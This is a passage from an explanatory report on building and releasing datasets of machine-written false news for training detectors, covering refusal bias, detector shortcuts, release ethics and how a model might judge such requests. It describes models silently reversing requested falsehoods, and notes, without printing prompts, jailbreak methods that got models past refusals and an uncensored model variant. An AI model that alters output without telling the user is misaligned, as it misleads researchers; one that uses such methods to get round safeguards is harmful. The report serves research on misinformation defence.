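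| Texts received | 450 | 200 |
| Share of requests | 50% | 50% |
| Share of texts received | 69% | 31% |
| Weight per text | 1.11 | 2.50 |

The overall refusal rate of 35 percent does not show this change in the mix of topics. A detector that catches 90 percent of the false gardening texts and 60 percent of the false vaccine texts would catch 81 percent of the texts the team received, but only 75 percent of the mix the team wanted.

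The team can correct this by giving each text a weight equal to the number of requests on its subject divided by the number of texts received on that subject. The 450 gardening texts then count as 500, and so do the 200 vaccine texts. In testing, the team multiplies each result by its weight before averaging, which restores the 75 percent. In training, it multiplies each text's penalty, −log *p*, by the weight.

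Weighting has a cost, because the vaccine results still depend on only 200 texts. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

*n*ₑ = (∑ *w*ᵢ)² / ∑ *w*ᵢ²,

which here is about 554. For estimating an overall average, the 650 weighted texts are roughly as informative as 554 equally weighted ones. Any wrong label among the vaccine texts also counts 2.25 times as much as one among the gardening texts.

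A simpler correction is to discard texts until every subject has the same number, which would be 200 in this example. Wang, Koneru and colleagues did this when they reduced each topic in ManyFake to the same number of articles for every generation strategy. Discarding texts avoids large weights, but here it would lose 250 usable gardening texts.

Neither correction helps if the model refuses a subject entirely. The weight would be 500 divided by zero, with no text to apply it to. Sittar and colleagues had previously worked with news about the Syrian war, but they switched to vaccination because language models refused to process the war news. A team that still needed the original subject would have to get examples from another source, such as a fact-checking archive.

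Weighting can also fail within a subject. If the model wrote the 200 mildest vaccine claims and refused the 300 most dangerous ones, giving the mild claims more weight would not make them resemble the dangerous ones. The team should therefore record each claim's severity and type as well as its subject, and check for gaps in each group.

Uneven refusals can also bias a detector by subject. Suppose the team adds 500 true texts on each subject, and the model refuses none of those requests. Then 47 percent of the gardening texts are false, but only 29 percent of the vaccine texts are. A detector could improve its training score by labeling vaccine texts as true more often. If the model had refused every request for a false vaccine text, all the vaccine examples would be true. Training would then push the detector to label any vaccine text as true, even though vaccines were the subject on which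 the model had rated false texts most dangerous. Weighting the false texts, or using equal numbers of true and false texts within each subject, removes this bias as long as some false texts remain.

### Whether generated tweets improved a classifier

The COVID-19 experiment by Choi and colleagues is unusual because it measured both refusals and the performance of the resulting classifier. The classifier labels a tweet's stance on a false claim, which is slightly different from labelling a text as true or false. A tweet that opposes a false claim is usually true, but the classifier can detect the opposition without determining that the claim is false.

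The team started with a model that had already learned to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. They trained it further on real claim–tweet pairs and tested it on other real pairs. The largest experiment used 5,000 real pairs, to which they planned to add 20,000 more. Four language models wrote new tweets from a claim, the desired stance and three examples. For comparison, the team used three methods that cannot refuse: back-translation, simple word edits (EDA) and random insertion of punctuation (AEDA).

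A trained classifier gave each generated tweet a refusal score from 0 to 1, and the team discarded tweets that scored above 0.9. Most scores were close to 0 or 1, so a slightly different cut-off would probably have made little difference.

The table gives the refusal rates and the results, averaged over five training runs. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three stances, so a rare stance counts as much as a common one.

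| Added training data | Refusal rate (%) | Macro F1 | F1, supports | F1, opposes | F1, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | .773 | .733 | .718 | .869 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | .793 | .764 | .733 | .882 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | .787 | .794 | .693 | .873 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 | .765 | .775 | .651 | .869 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.7 | .692 | .686 | .627 | .762 |
| Back-translation | – | .789 | .758 | .745 | .863 |
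| EDA | – | .783 | .763 | .724 | .861 |
| AEDA | – | .722 | .693 | .659 | .815 |

GPT-4o's tweets raised the detector's score by only .020, and back-translation raised it almost as much. With smaller training sets, the results were inconsistent, and the simpler methods often did better than the language models.

Across the four language models, a higher refusal rate always goes with a lower score. Choi and colleagues suggest that the models' safeguards were partly responsible for the weak results, but they did not test this. With only four models, this order would occur by chance one time in 24. The models also differ in many other ways, including how well they imitate tweets. AEDA, which involves no refusals, also lowered the score, to .722, so added data can lower the score for other reasons.

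The loss of refused tweets cannot easily explain the result for GPT-3.5. If the team sent it 20,000 requests, about 16,260 tweets would have remained after filtering. Having fewer useful tweets should have made the improvement smaller, but the classifier did worse than it had with no added tweets. Something about the tweets GPT-3.5 did write, or about the mixture that remained, probably made the classifier worse.

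A shortage of tweets supporting false claims is unlikely to be the main cause of the lower scores. GPT-3.5 might have refused mostly when the team asked for such tweets, leaving too few of them, but the score for supporting tweets fell by .047, less than the scores for opposing tweets (.091) and neutral ones (.107).

Reversed claims are another possible cause. The refusal filter would have let through the GPT-4o tweet that rejected the garlic cure, and the classifier would have learned to label a rebuttal as support. Frequent errors of this kind should make it worse at recognising opposing tweets. Its score on opposing tweets fell when it was trained with tweets from Llama, Qwen and GPT-3.5, but rose slightly with GPT-4o's. Choi and colleagues did not count reversed claims for each model, so they cannot tell how much of the loss these errors caused.

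A more direct test would use one generator throughout. Researchers could take GPT-4o's tweets, remove the ones corresponding to GPT-3.5's refusals, and train the classifier again. A second run could instead remove the same number at random, to separate the effect of missing subjects from the effect of having less data. A third run could reverse a known share of the remaining tweets.

### Detectors that learn subject or style

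A detector can do well on its test set without having learned to recognise falsehood. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested for this with 14 existing collections of fake news, rumours and disinformation, plus two they made by changing the answers to factual questions.

Researchers arranged the data so that an irrelevant feature predicted the label in training but misled the detector in testing. For example, false items might mostly concern one topic during training and a different one during testing. They compared this detector with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen items. When topic was the misleading feature, the accuracy of DeBERTa, a language model often used for classification, fell on 12 of the 16 collections, and the average fell from 82 to 73 percent.

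| Collection | Accuracy after random training (%) | Accuracy when topic misleads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tianchi | 80.7 | 35.1 |
| Twitter15 | 73.9 | 47.8 |
| Pheme | 79.7 | 64.1 |
| PolitiFact | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| GossipCop | 88.2 | 85.3 |
| AntiVax | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Celebrity | 63.2 | 78.9 |

The effect depends on the collection. Some of the test sets also seem to have been very small. The Twitter15 percentages, for example, are consistent with a test set of only 23 items. The large fall on Tianchi is unlikely to be chance, but the smaller differences could be.

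Style had a much stronger effect when a language model controlled it. Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 8B rewrite the texts with simple or complex vocabulary, linked vocabulary to the label during training, and changed the link in the test. DeBERTa's average accuracy fell from 80.2 to 6.4 percent. Guessing between two labels would give about 50 percent, so the detector was evidently relying on vocabulary even when it pointed to the wrong label.

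This collapse happened because vocabulary predicted the label during training. When the team rewrote texts without linking the style to the label, accuracy changed only slightly. Two language models that judged the texts without training on the collections were hardly affected, but they had been right only 54 and 59 percent of the time to begin with.

A synthetic dataset also links authorship to the label if a language model writes all the false articles and journalists write all the true ones. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that existing detectors often labelled machine-written text as fake even when it was true. Adding machine paraphrases of real news to the training data reduced this bias. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (2023) describes the reverse problem, in which detectors performed much worse after a language model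 changed the style of the news.

A text's style can help identify its source without showing whether the text is true. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which stylistic features separated highly partisan news from mainstream news with an F1 of 0.78 but identified fake news with an F1 of only 0.46.

Results on paraphrased misinformation also vary between collections. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) compares detectors on human-written falsehoods and on language models' paraphrases of them. Detectors based on language models did well on both kinds of COVID-19 text. On LIAR, a collection of short political claims, no detector did best on every kind of text, and an older type of neural network detected the human-written falsehoods better than the language models did. A detector's good score on one subject is therefore weak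 evidence of how it will do on another.

Synthetic data can still help. *MisSynth* reports that training on generated arguments significantly improved a model's ability to classify faulty reasoning on MISSCI, an existing benchmark about distorted scientific findings. Sittar and colleagues found that BERT improved when synthetic articles made up a small share of its training data. Huang and McKeown's PropaNews, described earlier, also improved detection of human-written disinformation. In these projects the researchers controlled what the model changed, which may have made the examples more useful than freely written falsehoods. However, *MisSynth* warns that generated examples are often formulaic, and that a detector trained on them may miss the more varied misinformation people encounter.

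The type of falsehood also affects the score. Wang, Koneru and colleagues found that advanced language models detected almost all the completely invented stories in ManyFake but were much less reliable when a subtle falsehood appeared among accurate statements. A single average could hide this weakness if most of the stories in a test set were completely invented.

A team can check whether its detector relies on machine style by testing it on four groups of equal size: true and false texts by people, and true and false texts by a language model. A detector that labels all machine-written text false and all human-written text true would score 100 percent on a test containing only true human-written texts and false machine-written ones. On all four groups it would score 50 percent, because it would mislabel every false human-written text and every true machine-written one. The false human-written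 texts should come from fact-checkers' records and concern events that do not appear in the training data. The team should also report results separately for each subject, especially those that the generating model often refused.

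## Documenting and releasing a dataset of false text

After checking its texts and its detector, a team has to decide what to publish. It may have the false texts, the prompts that produced them, code, human labels and sometimes a model trained to write falsehoods. Other researchers need most of this to repeat the work, but propagandists could use some of it. Teams with similar material have made very different choices.

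| Project | Open to everyone | Restricted | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, by Zellers and colleagues | Code and smaller models; the largest model from September 2019 | The largest model until then; the collection of real news | – |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Texts, requests and code | – | – |
| PerDisNews, by Zugecova and colleagues | Code for analysing the texts | Texts | Exact requests and the code that sent them |
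| VEX-Bench, by Huang and colleagues | Code | Generated articles, if released | Contact details in the articles |

### The release of Grover in 2019

The Grover team made its decision during an argument about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI considered the full model too dangerous to release and at first gave researchers only a weaker version. Eric Zelikman defended OpenAI in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a March 2019 article in the online AI magazine The Gradient. He replied to people who compared GPT-2 with Photoshop that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the fast.ai website, took no side on the release but repeated advice to learn from computer security, a field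 that has long dealt with knowledge that helps both attackers and defenders.

In June 2019 the Grover team published its code and smaller models, and it gave the largest model to more than 30 research teams that applied. Rowan Zellers explained why in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought the model could do little damage for now, because detectors caught most of its articles and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep its output on message. He also thought a serious adversary could build something better, since the largest Grover had cost only about $35,000. He argued that researchers could not study attacks or build good defences without a strong generator.

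The cost argument applies only to people who have $35,000 and the skill to use it. Withholding the largest model might still have stopped a hoaxer working alone.

In the team's experiments, a detector built from the largest model was 91.6 percent accurate on that model's articles, while one built from the next size down, which was already public, was 79.5 percent accurate. Withholding the largest model would therefore have lowered defenders' accuracy by about 12 points, but only against someone who had that model or an equally good one.

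Text from a weaker model also helped with detection. A detector trained on between 16 and 256 articles from the largest Grover did no better than guessing. Adding several thousand articles from a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to about 78 percent. A team can therefore give defenders part of the benefit without releasing its strongest generator.

The benefit did not last. In 2023, Vykopal and colleagues tested Grover's detector on articles from newer models. It had a 59 percent chance of ranking a machine-written article as more suspicious than a human-written one, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The best detector they tested scored 97 percent on the same measure.

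Zellers was unhappy with his vetting system because checking every applicant took a lot of time and his team had made up the rules alone. He wanted researchers to agree on shared rules, and suggested that a paper's reviewers might vote on whether to release its model. On 17 September 2019 the team dropped the application form. *Grover*, the project's GitHub page, gives the reasons: several months had passed, other groups had released large models, and Grover was too expensive to run to be of much use outside research. People still had to apply for the collection of real news.

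### Sharing texts and withholding requests

Vykopal and colleagues published their requests, 1,200 texts and code for research use only. They argue that the public has a right to know what these models can do, and that withholding the texts would protect nobody because anyone could generate a similar set with ChatGPT for about $10.

Three of the same researchers later worked on PerDisNews, the collection of personalised false articles, and that team was more cautious. Zugecova and colleagues considered publishing either the texts or the requests, but not both. They judged the requests more dangerous, because a propagandist could easily reuse an effective one for many false stories, so they keep the exact wording of the requests secret. Researchers can ask for the texts, but only for non-commercial work, and they may not pass them on.

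Huang and colleagues promise to control any release of their articles, but do not specify in their ethics statement who could have access. They also mask contact details, but the naming of real people is a larger problem. Depending on the model, 5 to 36 percent of the people named in the invented articles were real, compared with only 2 to 6 percent of the contacts. In an example they print, asterisks hide part of a phone number, but the article still contains a quotation that the model attributed to Jerome Powell of the Federal Reserve.

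Documenting and releasing a dataset of false text has already helped later research. Zugecova and colleagues borrowed narratives and settings from the earlier study. They also used its 1,200 texts, along with 73 false articles written by people, to choose and adjust three machine-text detectors, and they tested their LLM judge against the study's human labels.

Other teams can count the refusals in the PerDisNews texts again, but without the exact prompts they can't send the same requests to a new model to see whether it refuses more often. A propagandist has less need for the exact prompts, because the paper describes the general approach. Withholding them may therefore hinder replication more than misuse.

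### Does cheap generation make withholding pointless?

The $10 argument is strong for ordinary false articles about well-known stories. A propagandist who downloads them saves very little money and gets text from an old model. The human labels are worth much more, mainly to researchers. In the study by Vykopal and colleagues, two people read each of 840 texts. At five minutes per reading, that would take 140 hours and cost $2,100 at $15 an hour.

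The argument is weaker for requests, because a low price doesn't help if the model refuses. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the average share of invented articles that models did not refuse to write was 31.9 percent with direct requests and 99.5 percent with the most effective method. A request that works reliably can therefore be more useful than the articles it produces. However, Huang and colleagues took their methods from earlier papers, so keeping a new method secret removes only one of several options.

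Publishing an article that defames someone can also hurt that person, even if a stranger could have produced a similar one for a cent. Some of the 20 narratives in the study by Vykopal and colleagues accuse named public figures of crimes, and the public dataset has 60 texts on each narrative.

Later models can also be trained on public files and then tested on the same text. Zugecova and colleagues restrict their dataset partly to prevent excessive data mining.

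Because of these differences, a team can decide separately whether to release each part of a dataset. It can usually publish its labels, its direct requests and its articles about familiar falsehoods. It has more reason to restrict articles that defame real people. If it has found a way round a model's refusals, it can tell the developer privately before publishing anything, as is common in computer security. The developer can then fix a model that runs on its own servers, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

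### Models that write disinformation

Releasing a model carries a different risk from releasing a fixed set of articles, because the model's users can produce new text on any subject. In *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) ask whether researchers should publish models trained to write disinformation and, if so, how they could control the release. They suggest including ethical warnings in the model card, the document that accompanies a published model, but leave these questions for future work.

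Their own project shows why a researcher might want such a model. They built a search tool to help journalists and fact-checkers find texts that support a particular climate narrative, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is good because it feeds plants. A language model writes ten short texts arguing for the narrative, and the tool searches for real texts that resemble them. On a measure of search quality from 0 to 1, an ordinary search scored 0.299. The tool scored 0.468 with the standard Gemma 3 27B and 0.494 with a version that someone had modified to remove its refusals.

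Upravitelev and colleagues did not need the modified model to get the texts. They scanned 170 texts from each version and found no refusals in either. They suggest that the modified model did better because its texts were shorter and more direct. They used only models that were already public, so the project did not put a new disinformation model into circulation. Other teams could test a standard model on their own requests before deciding whether to train or release a modified one.

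### Ethics review

The ethics board at Zugecova and colleagues' institute approved both their research and the publication of their dataset. The team considered risks such as misuse by outsiders and interference in elections, with advice from specialists in ethics and law. They searched the texts for personal information and anonymised sensitive examples. They also planned to include a contact address for people who found something harmful about themselves. Their guidelines for annotators included regular breaks.

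This caution limited what the study could measure. The team chose not to show the articles to the students, parents or pensioners they were aimed at, or to hire a large group of outside readers. Instead, five of the authors rated 109 texts. Their ratings measure how well an article matched a description of pensioners, not whether real pensioners would believe it.

Huang and colleagues cite approvals from two Australian universities for the research behind their human review, in which they read the articles themselves. Ethics boards mainly protect people who take part in studies, so a project that involves only its authors and language models may not require a board's approval, even if its dataset could harm people outside the study. Its authors would do well to ask for a review of the release anyway.

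### What to record

A team should publish a record of how it made the data, whatever it decides to share. The table shows how much of that record four of these studies published.

| Item | Why a later user needs it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Versions of a model can refuse different things | Vykopal and colleagues and Zugecova and colleagues; the other two give model names |
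| Date | A developer can change a model without renaming it | Vykopal and colleagues (months); Zugecova and colleagues (half-year); Huang and colleagues (for an example article) |
| Requests made | Rates mean little without the number and wording of requests | Vykopal and colleagues; Huang and colleagues (number and sample wording); Zugecova and colleagues and Upravitelev and colleagues (number) |
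| Refusals by subject and language | Shows which examples are missing | None in full; Huang and colleagues give success rates by subject |
| Replacements used | Substitutes may differ in style or accuracy | None; two of the datasets still contain refusals |
| Screening method | Each method misses different failures | Vykopal and colleagues; Zugecova and colleagues; Upravitelev and colleagues |
| Error rate of the screening | Shows how many bad items probably remain | Vykopal and colleagues; Zugecova and colleagues (partly) |

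Even a careful paper can be unclear about how many requests it counted. Zugecova and colleagues report that Gemma 2 refused 66 percent of requests, but elsewhere they say it refused 152 of 378, which is 40 percent. The 152 refusals seem to come only from the 252 requests for personalised articles. If so, Gemma 2 refused 60 percent of those.

Later users of the dataset need a breakdown of refusals by subject and language to weight the remaining examples. The studies by Vykopal et al. and Zugecova et al. used only English, so they provide no evidence about refusals in other languages.

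Users also need to know whether a team replaced its refused items, left them out or kept the refusals in the file. Vykopal et al. and Zugecova et al. both kept the refusals. Their counts imply about 80 refusals among the 1,200 texts in Vykopal et al.'s dataset and about 300 among the 2,268 in Zugecova et al.'s PerDisNews. Someone who labeled all of PerDisNews "false articles" to train a detector would mislabel roughly one text in eight.

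The error rate should be measured against human labels. Zugecova and colleagues' LLM judge agreed closely with the phrase search on PerDisNews, but on the older dataset its labels for refusals and disclaimers had a correlation of only 0.54 with the human labels.

A complete record can be short. For an imaginary set of vaccine rumours, it might read: "We used Model X, version 2.1, on 10–12 March 2026. We sent 500 requests in English and 500 in Urdu; the wording is attached. The model refused 210 in English and 90 in Urdu, nearly all about childhood vaccines. We replaced 180 of these with claims from fact-checkers and left out the other 120. We searched the generated texts for refusal phrases. Two readers then checked 200 of the texts that passed and found six more refusals."

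## Whether a model can tell a researcher from a propagandist

Suppose two people each ask a model for 200 false posts about a flu vaccine, and both say they need them to train a detector. One is telling the truth, and the other plans to publish the posts. The model would write the same text for both. It can't check either story within the conversation, and if it marks every post as false, the second person can delete the marks in seconds. Making the posts less convincing would make them less useful to the second person, but also to the first, because a detector trained on unconvincing rumours would miss convincing ones.

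Even proof of a user's employer could mislead a model. In October 2026 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian influence operation that ran a sham research organisation in Latin America. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the organisation's local staff interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing who ran it. Any of them could have honestly told a model that they worked for a research centre.

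A model can't tell whether a user is a researcher or a propagandist, so it has to weigh what each could do with the text and what each would lose if the model refused.

### The case for refusing

A person can write a few convincing rumours in an hour, while a model can write thousands. Quantity matters partly because of the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement more believable after seeing it repeatedly. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that influence campaigns already exploit this by posting one message from many accounts. Repeated wording helps investigators identify such campaigns, and Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, points out that language models are less likely than human propagandists to repeat wording. But a detector also needs hundreds or thousands of varied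 examples, so treating a large request as a sign of propaganda would count against researchers too.

Writing a false article also costs much less than checking it. In tests by Huang and colleagues, generating an article cost an average of 0.13 US cents with Grok-4.1-Fast, the cheapest model, and 4.34 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most expensive. Checking one with an AI agent that searched the web cost about 15 to 22 cents. Invented articles often combined real institutions, such as the Federal Reserve, with experts who do not exist. Misleading rewrites of genuine reports kept references and attributions from the originals, which made them look more credible.

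The articles create work for fact-checkers only if somebody publishes them. Even then, fact-checkers can ignore an article that hardly anyone reads, and one check covers every copy of a story. The argument about fact-checkers' workload is therefore strongest against requests for many different, ready-to-publish stories.

A finished article saves a propagandist more work than a bare claim does. Vykopal and colleagues, who found that models supported false stories with invented names, events and statistics, warn that a flood of such details could be hard to check. Researchers need complete articles as examples for some detectors, but not for those that read single claims.

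The argument against writing false accusations about real people depends least on who is asking, because such an accusation can hurt a living person if it leaks, even from a careful researcher's dataset. Using invented people avoids this harm, but a detector trained on those examples can't learn to compare an accusation with a real person's record.

### The case for helping

A propagandist who meets a refusal can try another model. Vykopal and colleagues estimated that generating their whole dataset with ChatGPT would cost $10, which is less than a cent per text. Three years later, the articles that Huang and colleagues obtained with direct requests cost an average of 0.77 cents each.

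Musser estimated how much a refusal or a ban might cost a propagandist. Using reported wages and workloads at Russian influence operations, he put the cost of a hand-written social media post at between 6 cents and $1.91, with an average of 44 cents. He then assumed that a worker would review posts written by a model and publish only the usable ones. This is cheaper than writing by hand when

(*w*/(α*L*) + *c*) / *p* < *w*/*L*,

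where *w* is the hourly wage, *L* is the number of posts a worker can write in an hour, α is how many times faster the worker can review a post than write one, *c* is the cost of running the model, and *p* is the share of usable posts. Because *c* is tiny compared with wages, the condition is roughly α > 1/*p*. A worker who reviews posts four times as fast as he writes them saves money if more than a quarter are usable. In Musser's estimates, a reliable model could cut the cost of writing by up to 70 percent.

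Musser also considered a company that detects propagandists and bans their accounts. In a campaign of ten million posts, ideal monitoring could add between just under $1 million and $3.5 million to the propagandist's costs if the only alternative was writing by hand. If the propagandist could switch to an open-weight model that produced usable posts 90 percent as often, the added cost was less than $250,000, or 2.5 cents a post. Refusals should work in a similar way, adding only the difference in cost between using the model that refused and the next best option.

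That difference could be larger in a language that open-weight models write poorly. Researchers can use the same substitutes, so if another model will do the job equally well, a refusal does little to stop a propagandist or hinder a researcher. It does hinder a researcher who is studying one particular model's false text, because no other model can supply it.

Detectors need examples, which is another reason to help, but the benefit of any single request may be small. In the COVID-19 experiment by Choi and colleagues, even the best model's tweets improved the classifier barely more than back-translation did.

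Refusals also hinder candid users most. Campbell and colleagues argue this about network defenders, who often have to use approved tools, while attackers can choose models without safeguards. Among requests containing words such as "exploit", the models in their study refused 50.0 percent of those that mentioned authorisation and 28.7 percent of the rest. But judging by the study's other percentages, the 50 percent figure comes from only about ten requests.

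Biology researchers face similar problems. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that models given identical prompts refused between 0.6 and 94.9 percent of them. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that the benchmark's designers wrote as legitimate research requests.

A model may be able to refuse dangerous requests without refusing so many legitimate ones. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of computer security requests, five models refused every risky request but correctly helped with between 37.6 and 72.4 percent of the safe ones. A rule of helping with all requests for analysis and refusing everything else would have accepted 430 of the 587 safe requests and none of the 703 risky ones. The same rule would work badly for misinformation research, because a model following it could explain or label an existing rumour but would refuse every team that needed new examples.

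### Whether more false text does more harm

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that demand limits the spread of misinformation more than supply does. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees few of them, and a small group of very active users consumes most of them. Because attention is limited, a thousand extra articles may only compete with existing ones. Reliable news is also far more common, so AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content to shift the balance between them. The evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies, and the researchers accept that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

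Some of OpenAI's findings about real campaigns fit this view. In June 2026 the company reported that two China-linked operations had used ChatGPT to produce content about data centres and US tariffs, and judged that both attracted little or no genuine engagement, according to CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection*. According to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian operators banned that October mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and fake material was a minority of their AI work. But OpenAI can report only on campaigns it has caught, which may be the clumsier ones.

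AI also appears to make propagandists more productive. *Generative propaganda* examines a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI tools. Afterwards, the site published more disinformation on a wider range of subjects, and a survey experiment found its articles as persuasive as before. Stanford HAI's *AI Generated Propaganda* (2024) summarises an earlier experiment, which found that GPT-3 could write persuasive propaganda. Neither result shows that more people read the extra articles.

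Cheaper writing may also bring in new propagandists. An investigator at Alethea, a disinformation detection firm, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence services. But Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. The Russian operation of 2016 also needed far more than text. Its team of 400 published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, about two and a half per person, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

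An Iranian operation that OpenAI banned in October 2026 shows how a small number of texts can spread. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and draft pitches to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. That is six or seven a month, which one person could have written by hand. The operators also generated batches of political comments, but OpenAI found little evidence that these attracted much engagement, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

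On this evidence, another batch of ordinary false posts probably does little extra harm where such posts are already common. A text does more harm if it gets past an editor, defames somebody or misleads people just before they have to act.

### What a request reveals

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content instead of the user's stated intent. The criteria are how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how risky the attack is, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

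A similar approach could work for false text. Let *q* be the share of people making a certain request who are legitimate researchers. Let *B* be the benefit to a researcher and *H* the harm a propagandist could do, both measured against what each could achieve without the model's help. Helping does more good than harm on average if

*qB* > (1 − *q*)*H*.

If 98 percent of the people making a request are researchers, helping is worthwhile unless *H* is more than 49 times *B*. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the actual percentage for requests like these, so the formula can only help structure the judgement.

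Some features of a request are evidence about *q*. A model could update its estimate with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that the user is a researcher by

*P*(feature | researcher) / *P*(feature | propagandist).

Suppose the odds that a requester is a researcher rather than a propagandist are 49 to 1, every researcher explains the purpose of the request, and half of all propagandists invent a similar explanation. An explanation then doubles the odds to 98 to 1. If all propagandists give one, the odds stay at 49 to 1, and the explanation doesn't help the model tell the two groups apart. If propagandists give explanations more often than researchers do, an explanation is a reason for suspicion. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may distrust claims of authorisation because attackers often make false ones.

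Other features limit *H* no matter who is asking. These are more useful because a propagandist who imitates them usually has to give up something he wants.

| Feature | Why it might favour helping | Could a deceiver imitate it at no cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in separate fields | The text may be going into a dataset | Yes, he can delete them |
| A true version of each false text | Detectors need both | Almost, since the extra text costs about a cent per article |
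| A small quantity | It limits how much he can publish | Often, by spreading requests over several accounts |
| Invented people and organisations | A leak would harm nobody real | Partly, since he can insert real names, but the details may not fit |
| No living person named | It avoids defamation | Not if he wants a ready-made smear |
| No current election or emergency | Readers are less likely to act on the text | Not if he wants to influence that event |
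| No instruction to persuade a particular audience | The text is less effective as propaganda | Not without losing the targeting or adding it elsewhere |

The absence of these features doesn't prove bad intent. A team may need texts about a current epidemic, for example, because its detector has to work during that epidemic.

Models have sometimes refused less often when a request targeted a particular audience, although targeting should make them more cautious. When Zugecova and colleagues requested false articles, the reported refusal figure was 5.2 percent with no named audience and 3.5 percent with a detailed description of one, such as parents or pensioners. These figures match the study's other counts only if they are shares of all the texts, so the actual refusal rates were probably about 16 and 10 percent. The detailed requests were also longer, which may explain some of the difference.

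### Five requests

The requests below are invented, and in each case the user says that the text is for training or testing a detector.

A student supplies a 2015 news report about a bridge repair and asks for a copy in which the cost is ten times too high. The model should help. She could change the number herself faster than she could write the request, so refusing would protect nobody. Moving the story to an invented bridge would make the text slightly safer, but the copy would no longer match the original report, which she needs for comparison. If the model left the cost unchanged without telling her, she would label an accurate report as false, and her detector would learn to flag a number that matches its source.

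A team asks for 50 pairs of statements about an invented clinic. In each pair, one statement agrees with a short record of the clinic's prices and opening hours, and the other contradicts it. Full help is again the best answer. A propagandist could insert the name of a real clinic, but 50 false statements about prices and opening hours would save him little work. If the team also wanted false advice about doses, the model could leave out any that would be dangerous to follow and tell the team what it left out. If the model refused the whole request, the team might use a real clinic instead. If it replaced the false statements with true ones without telling the team, both statements in each pair would agree with the record but have opposite labels, so the detector would be trained on contradictory examples.

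The request for 200 posts about a flu vaccine is harder to judge. Suppose the user wants the posts to repeat rumours that fact-checkers have already rejected, and also wants 200 accurate posts. At Musser's average of 44 cents per post, writing the false ones by hand would cost a propagandist $88, and using another model would cost much less. The added harm is therefore probably small, but a convincing post could still lead someone to avoid a vaccine.

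A model could give narrower help by writing each rumour as a plain one-sentence claim, without a personal story, and writing the realistic posts about an invented vaccine. The researcher would get examples of both the real claims and the style, but not together, so the detector might still miss a moving story about the real vaccine. This is a reasonable answer to an anonymous user, though full help would be reasonable if the developer had checked who was asking. A flat refusal would leave a gap in the dataset on the subject the detector needs to cover. Silently reversing the claims would be worse, because it would label accurate corrections of vaccine rumours as "false" and teach the detector to flag health agencies' advice.

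A political scientist asks a model for a news article falsely reporting that a named, serving minister took a bribe. The model should refuse to write about the real minister, because a single leaked article could damage her reputation. It should offer to write about an invented minister, or to help analyse published smears that fact-checkers have rejected. These alternatives can't test whether a detector has accurate information about the real minister's record, but the researcher can test that with existing examples. If the model instead wrote, without telling the researcher, that investigators had cleared the minister, the researcher would label the article "false", and readers of the published dataset might conclude that she was guilty.

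The last request is for 400 posts about a vote next month, each giving a different group of voters a plausible reason to believe the date has changed. The model should refuse, even if the user also asks for labels and accurate versions and gives a detailed research purpose. The posts would be ready to use, and a correction might reach voters too late. A propagandist might get such posts elsewhere, but the possible harm is much greater than in the vaccine example, and researchers have safer options. The model could write a few untargeted posts about an invented election, or help label false posts from past elections. If it appeared to comply but silently gave the correct date in some of the 400 posts, a detector trained on them could flag accurate voting information just before the vote.

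### Open refusal and silent alteration

A researcher can deal with an open refusal much more easily than with a silent change. Of the 144 refusals without explanation that Li and colleagues collected from GPT-4o, 72 percent had identical wording. A simple program can remove these, although the user doesn't learn from them what was wrong with the request. Refusals from newer models more often include reasons, in varied wording, so they are harder for a program to recognise but more helpful to a person.

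A refusal filter misses posts that reverse the rumour they should support, and these take longer to find than refusals. Checking 200 posts against their rumours, at a minute per post, takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. At $15 an hour, that costs $50, far more than generating the posts.

A propagandist who reviews his posts before publishing them, as in Musser's model, will notice a reversed claim and discard it. If the language model silently reverses one post in ten, his cost per usable post rises by only about 11 percent (1/0.9 = 1.11). A researcher who generates hundreds of examples automatically may never read the reversed ones, so they can stay in the dataset and ruin it.

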